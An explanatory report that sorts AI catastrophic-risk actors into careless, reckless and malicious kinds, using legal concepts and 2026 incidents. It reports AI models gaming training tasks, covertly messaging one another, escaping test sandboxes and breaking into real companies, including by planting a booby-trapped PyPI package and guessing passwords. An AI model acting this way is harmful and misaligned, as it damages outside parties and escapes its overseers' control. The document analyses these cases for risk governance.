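# Careless, reckless and malicious actors as sources of AI risk

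## Three kinds of dangerous actor and why they respond to different remedies

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI leads to harm on the scale of a whole society or beyond, up to human extinction. Researchers can study it by examining what a system can do and how it fails, or by sorting the people and organisations that build, release or use the system according to what they know and want. Sorting actors is useful because a measure that stops one kind may have no effect on another.

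A careless actor does not recognise that what it builds or releases carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. A reckless actor recognises the risk and does not want the harm, but takes the risk anyway without adequate justification. A malicious actor wants the harm, as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as winning a war.

Suppose a small company puts a new AI model online for anyone to download, and the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company is careless if nobody there thought to test for this ability. A larger company is reckless if it runs the test on its own model, gets an alarming result and releases the model anyway because a competitor will launch next week. A man who downloads either model to start an epidemic is malicious. A test result might well have stopped the small company. It did not stop the larger one, and it would have encouraged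 the man by showing that the model could help him.

Developers who recognise a risk are reckless only if they go ahead "without adequate justification". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a magazine essay on liability, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all signed a public statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. All three lead frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their signatures are strong evidence that they recognise the risk, but do not establish recklessness, because their reasons for going ahead might be adequate. Criminal law also has to judge whether such reasons are good enough when it grades states of mind.

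### Error, terror and the gap between them

The older literature mostly distinguishes two kinds of actor. In *Our Final Century* (2003), a book on threats to human survival, the British astronomer Martin Rees wrote of "error" and "terror", thinking of individuals and small groups more than governments. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, finds the same pair in a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divided sudden disasters into accidents and deliberate acts of destruction. In Jones's account, error includes the escape of a virus that scientists had altered to understand pandemics, and terror includes the deliberate release of an engineered virus. According to *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a panel description from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Rees made a strong case that error is at least as troubling as terror. He later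 told Scientific American that "bioerror and bioterror" stood highest on his personal risk register for the next 10 to 20 years.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) distinguishes error from terror by what the agent intended, since the two can have identical consequences. Torres imagines a world X, whose gentle inhabitants have many technologies that could wipe them out, and a world Y, whose warlike inhabitants have only one. Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, even though X has more of these technologies; the main threat to X is a mistake. Torres thinks that in the real world far more agents could cause an existential disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose, since most terrorists and states have aims that require a surviving world.

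Some philosophers have discussed using drugs or genetic engineering to make people more empathetic. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, accepts that a more peaceable population would be safer from terror, but sees no connection between moral character and avoiding accidents, so the treatment might do nothing about error. The proposal is far-fetched, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. A company full of conscientious people can miss a danger that none of them has thought to look for.

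Error and terror can also occur in the same actor. Torres describes a doomsday cult that accidentally releases its pathogen while preparing for the chosen day, and a state that fires nuclear missiles to subdue its enemies but, through a miscalculation, fires enough to cause a nuclear winter that ends civilisation. The state acted maliciously in attacking its enemies, but it caused the nuclear winter through carelessness. So which kind of actor it is depends on which harm is being considered.

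The company that ran the test and released the model anyway falls between "error" and "terror", because it understood the danger but wished nobody ill. Jones reports similar criticism from 2018 onwards, that focusing on villains and blunderers hides the institutions and incentives under which both act. The CSER panel looked for a driver of risk between error and terror, and proposed global injustice. Elites often produce injustice deliberately, but they seldom appreciate its effect on global risk, let alone intend that effect. By the two questions above, they are careless about catastrophe even when the injustice is deliberate. The reckless developer differs from them because it does appreciate the risk.

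*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies risks by two questions close to the ones used here. The first is whether the people behind a risk know about the possible harm and, if so, whether they intend it. The second is how many people it takes to cause the harm, with the boundary between "few" and "many" at around one hundred thousand or one million. Together, the answers give six classes. For small groups, harm that nobody foresaw is an "unseen" risk, harm foreseen as a possibility but not intended is an "accident" risk, and intended harm is a "malicious" risk. The matching names for large groups are "latent", "commons" and "conflict" risk. A risk can move from one class to another. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk for the decades in which nobody understood the effect on the climate. Now that people know about the damage and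 burn the fuel anyway, it looks more like a commons risk.

Frontier developers are hard to place in this grid. Each is a small group of people, but it faces something like a commons problem, in which most of the damage falls on others and holding back alone achieves little.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose different remedies for different classes of risk. For unseen and latent risks, they recommend regular scanning for new dangers and organisations in which warnings reach the people who decide. They add safety routines, law and insurance for accidents, cooperation between the parties for commons risks, and work to counter extremism for malicious risks. They also warn that if creating a catastrophic risk becomes more blameworthy, people will have a stronger reason both to avoid creating one and to hide any they do create.

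### The Critch and Russell decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of "societal-scale" risks, gives the fullest version of the distinction for AI. Its structure is based on the fault trees used in safety engineering, which start from a disaster and branch through yes-or-no conditions until they cover every possible route to it. Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number. They chose questions about accountability because the answers bear on where to look for a risk and what policy might work against it.

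The questions below sort cases in which AI has caused harm at the scale of a society. Each question after the first applies only if the answer to the previous one was yes. This report adds the last column, as Critch and Russell do not use the words "careless", "reckless" or "malicious".

| Question | Answer | Type of harm | Kind of actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single one |
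| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. "Bigger than expected" | Careless |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. "Worse than expected" | Careless |
| Did they intend harm to anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference | Reckless |
| Were they primarily state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Malicious |
| Were they primarily state actors? | Yes | 6. State weaponization | Malicious |

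Type 1 covers cases where there is no single developer to inform, restrain or stop. One example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.

Critch and Russell illustrate type 2 with a story about a chatbot that helps people talk through stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost no regrets, so its makers put a free version online. More than half of people aged 20 to 30 end up using it. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress, and when whole groups of friends hear the same advice, they leave their jobs and courses together. The makers misjudged the scale of the bot's impact, and the trial could not have revealed this effect because it had not recruited groups of friends.

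In Type 3, by contrast, the makers intend a large effect but wrongly expect it to be beneficial. For example, a technology giant gives over a billion users an assistant that drafts their email and explains each draft. The assistant learns from users' approval, and users approve more often when the explanation makes them slightly nervous about the person they are writing to. Over some years, much of the population becomes anxious and easy to offend. The makers measured how much people used the assistant but never asked how they felt about their email.

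Both stories are about carelessness, and in both, a missing piece of information could have changed the outcome. Critch and Russell's remedies follow from this. For type 2, they suggest professional standards under which developers try to predict a product's reach, and systems that behave more cautiously as more copies of them run. For type 3, they want developers to focus directly on whether a product is beneficial, whereas the email company had focused on whether it was used.

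For Type 4, more information is no longer enough. In the accompanying story, a firm called X-corp runs an automated system that keeps trying out small changes to its product. The system finds that the firm gains users when existing users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems to be a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them brings in an outside auditor, who cannot make sense of the system, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. The auditor finds no fault and the company carries on. Critch and Russell conclude that safe methods must become industry standards that nobody can ignore, with continual examination like that of food and drug companies, and that AI systems must be interpretable enough that indifferent creators cannot "look the other way".

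In type 5, someone could alter delivery-drone software so that the drones carry explosives, or alter a therapy program to inflict trauma. A developer can build in a check that refuses dangerous requests, but a skilled user can remove it. Critch and Russell therefore propose obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that it still works but its parts are hard to separate. In 2023 the rigorous versions were too inefficient for practical use. Obfuscation might also hold back states without strong AI laboratories of their own. For the more capable states of type 6, they suggest AI tools for mediation and for shared control of powerful systems, but concede that this is a long shot.

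The tree matches the three kinds closely, with two exceptions. It has no question about whether a risk was justified, so a developer that foresaw a substantial risk and had excellent reasons for taking it would still be classed as type 4, alongside X-corp, if the harm occurred. Its questions also concern a technology's creators, whereas the drone example involves both the company that wrote the software and the person who altered it. One catastrophe can involve a careless or reckless developer and a malicious user, and each needs a different remedy.

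### What coding by intent does to the reckless

Simpler schemes are based on intent alone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. It first separates deaths caused by an intent to kill from those that were not, then divides the intentional cases by whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI held that intent. Its unintentional scenario is a machine economy in which solar panels gradually replace farmland and most people starve. Many people in the story accept this as an inevitable side effect of progress. The unintentional category therefore includes both people who are careless and people who know about the harm but are indifferent to it.

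*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of AI risks, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, run mainly from MIT and the University of Queensland. The database divides risks differently. It codes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one, and "other" if the source does not make the intent clear. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent of the total, and "other" makes up 30 per cent.

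Read literally, the definition counts a foreseen side effect as intentional, like terrorism, even when nobody wanted it. A gamble is harder to classify, because a developer that sees a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and goes ahead does not, in the ordinary sense, expect a catastrophe. Slattery and colleagues' example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive or to show bias, which suggests that they had design in mind more than indifference. Either way, the category doesn't separate out reckless developers, and the even split reflects how 74 frameworks presented their risks, not how much danger comes from malice. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

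The MIT team also applies this coding to real events. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, the shares of reported incidents that were caused intentionally and that involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have both been rising. Language models assign the codes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight such models with two expert reviewers on reports of only 10 incidents, which is weak evidence that the trend is reliable. Fraud is also much less severe than a catastrophe, and the people who commit it may not resemble those who would cause one.

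### The safeguard inequality

A small calculation shows why the kind of actor decides which remedy can work. It is this report's own simplification and comes from none of the works above. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a model causes catastrophe, at some cost to the developer: a longer round of testing, for instance, or tighter security around the model. A developer adopts a safeguard when

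c < s × d × L

Here c is the safeguard's cost to the developer, including delay and lost performance, and L is the total loss to everyone if the catastrophe happens. The term d is how much the developer *believes* the safeguard reduces the probability of catastrophe, and s is the share of L that the developer would bear. So d × L is the expected loss that the safeguard prevents, and s × d × L is the developer's share of it.

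Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and a $15 billion safeguard would actually cut its probability by 1 percentage point. The developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it, so s, its share of the loss, is 0.1. The safeguard is worth 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion, to the world, far more than it costs. But it is worth only a tenth of that, $10 billion, to the firm, which is less than it costs. A firm that knows all this and considers only its own finances will decline the safeguard. The other nine-tenths of the loss is an externality, harm that falls on others and that the firm therefore leaves out of its calculation.

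Now suppose the firm is careless. It sees hardly any danger, so it believes the safeguard cuts the probability by only 0.01 of a percentage point. It therefore values the gain at 0.1 × 0.0001 × $10 trillion, or $0.1 billion, far below the safeguard's $15 billion cost. Someone then shows the firm the true figure. Its estimate of the gain rises a hundredfold, to $10 billion, but that is less than the cost, so the firm still rejects the safeguard. It is now reckless rather than careless, because saving its shareholders $5 billion is hardly an adequate reason to deny the world $100 billion.

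A larger potential catastrophe does not strengthen the firm's incentive either. If L were $100 trillion, the safeguard would be worth $1 trillion to the world, but the firm would still have only its own $1 trillion to lose, so s would fall to 0.01 and the safeguard would still be worth $10 billion to the firm. A court cannot make up the difference afterwards. The Noema essay starts from the observation that nobody can hold developers liable for a catastrophe too large to insure.

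The inequality covers only one decision by one firm, leaves out what rivals do, and assumes that nobody in the firm cares about the other nine-tenths. A developer that does care behaves as though s were larger, and might adopt the safeguard without outside pressure.

A malicious actor counts the harm as a gain, at least in part, so the right-hand side turns negative and every cut in the probability of catastrophe is a loss to the actor. Such an actor would refuse the safeguard not only at $15 billion but even if it were free. An actor given accurate information about d would only learn how much damage the safeguard would prevent.

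The remedies therefore act on different parts of the calculation. Information corrects d, which is enough when the safeguard is cheap enough. At a cost of $5 billion, the briefing would have changed the firm's mind. Research that makes safety cheaper lowers c, which in this example has to fall below $10 billion. Liability and insurance raise s, which would have to exceed 0.15. A common rule that binds all competing developers can compensate for the firm's limited stake by penalizing the omission of the safeguard, and here any penalty over $5 billion would be enough. Denial of capability means keeping dangerous models, computing power, materials or knowledge out of someone's reach. It changes none of the terms, so the malicious actor still wants the catastrophe but lacks the means to cause it.

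## Deciding which kind of actor a developer is

To choose among these remedies, a regulator, funder or worried employee needs to know what a developer believes about the danger and whose losses it takes into account. Outsiders can't see either, but they can examine, in this order, what the developer has heard and said about the danger, what it does when a safeguard is expensive, whether it would gain from the harm itself, and how far the evidence can be trusted.

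The label "careless", "reckless" or "malicious" applies to one decision about one harm. A developer may test thoroughly whether its models help people make biological weapons and never consider that the models might break into other people's computers.

### What the developer has heard and said

Signed statements are the easiest evidence to find. The 2023 statement on extinction has been followed by "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A signature shows what one person recognises, so it matters more if that person also approves releases. Anthropic took a position as a company in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),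 writing that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing development as soon as possible.

A developer that has published the view that AI could cause a catastrophe can't plausibly claim later that it never considered the possibility. It can still claim that it saw no danger in a particular action, and an observer would need more specific documents to check that claim.

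Some developers publish reports on the risks of their own models. In March METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the company did not intend, was "very low but not negligible". In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support another of the company's arguments, that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

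A developer that recognises a risk but thinks it small isn't careless about that risk. Whether it is reckless depends on how small the risk really is and what reasons the developer has for taking it. Each outside review also gives the developer more information. After May, Anthropic knew of a specific weakness in its own argument, and an observer could check whether its next report addressed that weakness.

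Internal warnings can be more specific still, but outsiders rarely see them. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the gamble AI companies were taking. A resignation shows that somebody inside was alarmed, but much less about what that person had told management, and when. A memo that describes a failed test and reached the manager who approved the release is far stronger evidence than general alarm in a company chat.

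### What it does when a safeguard is expensive

The firm in the earlier example would pay up to $0.1 billion for its safeguard if it were unaware of the danger, up to $10 billion if it knew of the danger but counted only its own losses, and up to $100 billion if it also counted everyone else's.

The most useful thing to know about a developer is the price at which it stops paying. Careless and reckless firms would both refuse to pay $15 billion, so that refusal doesn't show which kind a firm is. Refusing to pay even $5 billion suggests that the firm doesn't see the danger, while a firm that pays $5 billion but refuses to pay $15 billion looks well informed and self-interested.

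There is no direct measure of how much a developer would give up for safety, but some sacrifices are visible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic reports that it discarded three days of training in February after the model began gaming its tasks, and froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April. It also reports moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic also paused some tests and training.

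Sacrifices made before an incident becomes public are better evidence of what a developer would give up for other people's safety than those made afterwards, when customers and politicians are watching. So Anthropic's April freeze counts for more than its summer pauses. But the company hasn't quantified what it gave up in the freeze, and repairing broken training environments probably also improves its product. If that benefit made up for the losses, the freeze is only weak evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice for others.

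### Whether it would gain from the harm

A simple test is to imagine that the harm never happens and ask whether the actor's plan has failed. LawShelf, a provider of law courses, gives the example of Wilma, who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to kill Fred and Betty and also kills the other 98 people on board. Her plan would still have worked if the other 98 had survived, but it would have failed if Fred and Betty had missed the flight.

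A developer that rushes out a dangerous model to beat a competitor passes this test easily, because it earns its money from the launch and would be relieved if nothing went wrong. X-corp, the fictional firm in Critch and Russell's story of wilful indifference, is a less clear case because its profit came from the trouble its users caused one another. If its managers understood this and kept the strategy for that reason, they were using the harm as a means to profit, which is close to malice. In that case, explaining the mechanism to them better might only have helped them exploit it.

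Hardly any company would profit from a catastrophe that killed its customers and staff. It is less obvious whether a state or armed group would gain from one, because its goal can be to destroy an enemy.

### How sure to be

Most of this evidence comes from the developer itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR's November review deserves more weight because METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, though Anthropic still chose what to share.

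An observer who is still unsure can brief the developer and watch what it does. Suppose a developer has skipped an important safety test, and is equally likely to be careless or reckless. Suppose 80 per cent of careless developers would run the test within a month of a clear briefing, but only 20 per cent of reckless ones would. If the month passes without a test, the probability that the developer is reckless rises from 50 to 80 per cent. These percentages are invented, and a real observer would have to guess them. The briefing is useful regardless, because it might prompt a careless developer to run the test, and the developer can no longer claim that nobody told it.

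If there is any serious suspicion of malice, the briefing should leave out technical details. Explaining to a reckless company how its model could help to make a virus may waste a month, but giving a terrorist the same explanation could do much more harm.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers have long had to sort people by what they knew and wanted. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, distinguishes four states of mind. The table shows how the code defines each one in relation to the result of an act.

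| State of mind | Requirement | Example | Kind of actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Someone releases a model to start an epidemic | Malicious |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A firm sells a model for profit, aware that an epidemic is practically certain to follow | Reckless, in an extreme form |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A firm sees an alarming test result and releases the model to beat a competitor | Reckless |
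| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | A firm never thinks to run the test | Careless |

For recklessness, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, given the purpose of the act and what the actor knew. The law uses this test, rather than a fixed percentage, to decide whether a risk was adequately justified. A surgeon may operate with a one-in-six chance of killing a patient who would otherwise certainly die, but nobody may take the same chance with a stranger's life in Russian roulette. A frontier developer that sees a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore has to show what the world would gain and why it could not gain the same thing more safely.

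Purpose can also be conditional. A group that will release a virus only if a government refuses its demands still acts with purpose under the *Model Penal Code*, even if it hopes the government gives in. Such a group is also malicious in practice, because it would reject even a free safeguard that took away its threat.

Carelessness is broader than negligence. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, adds a fifth level, "accident", for harm that nobody could have expected the actor to foresee. A developer at that level has done nothing blameworthy but would still benefit from information it lacks. Whether a developer was negligent matters to a court deciding whether to punish it, but much less to someone trying to prevent further harm.

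### What a company knows

These definitions are written for a single mind, but at an AI company one employee may see the test result, another may know what it means, and a third may approve the release. US federal courts usually attribute what employees do and know in the course of their work to the company, if the employees act at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1909, in a case about illegal railway rebates. The American Law Institute preferred a narrower rule for most ordinary crimes, under which a company is guilty only if its board or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it.

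Courts disagree about whether a company knows everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeals court upheld the conviction. In a 2010 civil case against the contractor SAIC, another appeals court refused to let the government prove a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees innocently knew.

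The events behind the Hugging Face breach show how much the choice of rule can matter, whether or not anyone broke the law. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in training had found a way to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the company responded on 5 July to an outage the agents had caused, the leaders in charge were unaware of the message board and of the messages' significance. They fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

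OpenAI knew about the unauthorised internet access from late May if any employee's knowledge counts as the company's, but it may not have known until July if only senior managers' knowledge counts. A briefing from outside would have added little, because some employees already had the information. The company needed a better way to pass the warning from the employees who saw it to the people who could stop the tests.

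### The informed sceptic and the wilfully ignorant

Some developers carry on after a briefing because they think the arguments are wrong. Yann LeCun, who spent more than a decade at Meta, much of it as chief AI scientist, has argued for years that fears of extinction are misplaced and that engineers can build AI systems with suitable objectives and guardrails. If the risk is real and substantial, someone with this view counts as careless because they don't recognise it. But they may be right about the risk, and repeating the briefing is unlikely to settle the matter.

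One can test whether a developer's scepticism is sincere by asking in advance what evidence would change its mind. It might name a model that copies itself out of a test environment without being instructed to. If that happens and the developer changes its plans, the doubt was sincere. If it keeps finding new reasons why the result doesn't count, something other than the evidence is driving the decision. It also helps to compare the developer's public statements with its private actions, because a firm that publicly dismisses a danger while quietly insuring itself against it isn't a sceptic.

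In law, an honest mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. A developer that sincerely believes there is no danger therefore isn't reckless, but may still be negligent if that belief was grossly unreasonable. An advantage of having the same rule for all developers is that it binds them whatever they think of the danger.

A wilfully ignorant developer suspects that the danger is real and avoids finding out so that it won't have to act. It might cancel a test, narrow one until the system is sure to pass, or tell staff not to put their worries in writing. From outside, this looks like carelessness because the files contain no alarming results.

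The US Supreme Court dealt with this behaviour in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A manufacturer had copied a competitor's fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s simpler test, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

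Recklessness requires only conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a 2 per cent chance of disaster may well be substantial when millions of lives are at stake. A developer that suspects such a risk and cancels the test is already reckless, even though 2 per cent does not meet the "high probability" requirement.

The distinguishing sign is that the developer took a deliberate step to avoid information, especially if avoiding it took more effort or money than getting it would have. Giving such a developer more information about the danger won't help, but a rule that requires testing and lets someone else do it might.

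### The sincere optimist and the unilateralist's curse

A developer may assess the evidence honestly, conclude that release is safe, and still be the wrong one to trust. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when several actors each judge whether to do something that any one of them can do alone and that affects everybody.

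Suppose five companies have similar models, and releasing any of them would leave the world $10 billion worse off. Each company estimates the effect independently and in good faith. Their estimates are −$23 billion, −$16 billion, −$10 billion, −$5 billion and +$4 billion. The average is correct, but the fifth company expects a benefit and releases its model. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines the outcome, even though the other four companies correctly expected harm.

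The risk of a harmful release grows with the number of companies. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful release for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With twenty companies, it is about 88 per cent. Real companies share research and hire from one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures.

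Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an actor in this position be less willing to go ahead than its own judgement suggests. It could pool its estimate with the others' or accept a majority vote, and either would have stopped the release in the example. It could also reason, without consulting the others, that if it alone wants to release, it has probably overestimated the benefits, just as the highest bidder at an auction has often overvalued the item.

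A developer's reaction to learning that others have held back similar models is a sign of whether it is sincerely optimistic or reckless. A sincere optimist wants to know why they held back and may wait for the answer, while a reckless developer sees a commercial opportunity. But the others' restraint is evidence of danger only if they held back for safety reasons, and not, for example, because their products weren't ready.

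### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Developers test how well their models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards to add before release. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built such exercises for several developers. Anthropic ran its Claude models on them without the usual safeguards against hacking, and told the models they had no internet access, when in fact a misconfiguration had left them connected.

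Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses four break-ins into real systems. The most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

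Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour partly to "recklessness", meaning their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Whether the company itself was reckless is a separate question that depends on what its people knew.

Anthropic knew a great deal about the general danger. It had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Anthropic wrote in its first account of the break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that testing models without safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained. But it also wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known this environment was open until Anthropic's own review in late July.

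The missing precautions would have taken little effort. Anthropic could have checked the connection before each test, told the models which systems were off limits, and monitored the tests as they ran. It had already frozen its training environments for a month and reassigned 150 engineers in a security drive that, by its own account, missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A firm that adopts such large safeguards but leaves out a simple one has probably overlooked it, because leaving it out saves so little. Anthropic also gained nothing from the break-ins, and the affected companies it could reach had not noticed them until it told them.

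On this evidence, Anthropic was careless about the open connection, even though it knew a lot about AI risk in general. A driver who knows that cars kill people can likewise fail to notice a red light. The *Model Penal Code* also requires courts to consider a defendant's state of mind separately for each element of an offence.

However, general knowledge makes the oversight harder to excuse. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit…* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, was surprised that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not anticipated such incidents after testing their models for so long, and that nobody was watching in real time. Her criticism comes close to an accusation of negligence. If a manager had considered live monitoring and dropped it to save time, that decision would have been reckless.

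The evidence supports only moderate confidence, because nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which has revised its account once. In July it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it conceded it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and employees.

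A repeat would be judged differently. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. A developer that has seen these figures and still leaves a connection unchecked is knowingly taking a risk, which makes it reckless.

Meta and Google had similar accidents with Irregular's tests. A Meta spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given a model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). That explains how the model got out, but not what Meta had done to prevent it. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked which standards governed the isolation of such tests, whether staff had followed them, and who could approve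 running a model with reduced safeguards. The answers would help to classify Meta's conduct, which was careless if the company had no standard because nobody had thought of the danger, but looks reckless if a manager knowingly waived an existing one.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google said the model stopped each time it realised the company was real. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, but the Google case became public only in mid-September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. The delay is relevant to judging how open Google is, but it reveals almost nothing about what Google knew in May.

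### Harm without a responsible actor

In these tests a few identifiable companies could have checked a connection, but some harms can't be traced to a failure by a few actors. The researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out "structural" risk, in which incentives push even competent, well-meaning people towards harmful results. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* compares this to the risk of an avalanche on a steep path used by many hikers, where moving the path may work better than trying to stop each person who might set off the snow.

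The essay treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so structural risks can overlap with the other kinds. Its example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overly cautious next to competitors' vehicles. A commenter objected to calling this an accident, because the engineers must have realised that the change made the car less safe. On that reading, competition led the engineers to act recklessly.

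In other cases it's hard to find anyone to blame. Critch and Russell illustrate their first type of harm, diffusion of responsibility, with a story about software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that companies begin to automate management altogether, and those that keep humans in charge can't match their competitors' prices. Each step is a reasonable business decision, but eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another, and nobody can easily stop them as they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

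The safeguard inequality shows how this can happen. Suppose ten firms could each keep humans in charge, at a cost of $15 billion per firm. If one firm does so while the others don't, the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe falls by only 0.01 of a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion to the whole world. Even a firm that cared about everyone's losses as much as its own would be right to decline to act alone. If all ten keep humans in charge, the probability falls by 5 percentage points, which is worth $500 billion for a total cost of $150 billion.

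None of the ten firms is careless, reckless or malicious when it declines to act alone, so sorting them by what they know and want won't explain the catastrophe or suggest how to prevent it. Better information would only confirm each firm's decision. A common rule that makes all ten act together would help.

The three categories become useful again when someone proposes such a rule. A firm that declines to act alone gives up almost no safety for the world, but one that helps defeat the rule may give up the full 5 percentage points. It might oppose the rule because it doesn't see the danger, because it sees the danger but prefers its profits, or because it has good reason to think the rule wouldn't work.

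## Informing developers who do not see the danger

Telling a developer about a danger costs far less than regulating the developer or paying for its safeguards, but it helps only if the developer didn't already know. Nobody has counted the careless developers, but researchers have asked people who work on AI what they know and what worries them. Most have heard that AI might be dangerous, but far fewer know the main arguments.

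### What AI researchers know and worry about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, roughly a tenth of the 1,090 people emailed. Two-thirds were academics. Sixty-three per cent said they had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system built to cure a disease and a system built to make money would both have a reason to stop anyone from switching them off, because neither could finish its task afterwards.

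Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" the idea, but this conflicts with the paper's table, where 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent or so knew a little about it, and an unknown share of the rest recognised the name.

Some of this ignorance is only about jargon. Field also asked about terms from ordinary machine learning, and 41 per cent of respondents knew equally little about Markov random fields, a statistical tool. In the same sample, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some respondents must have accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

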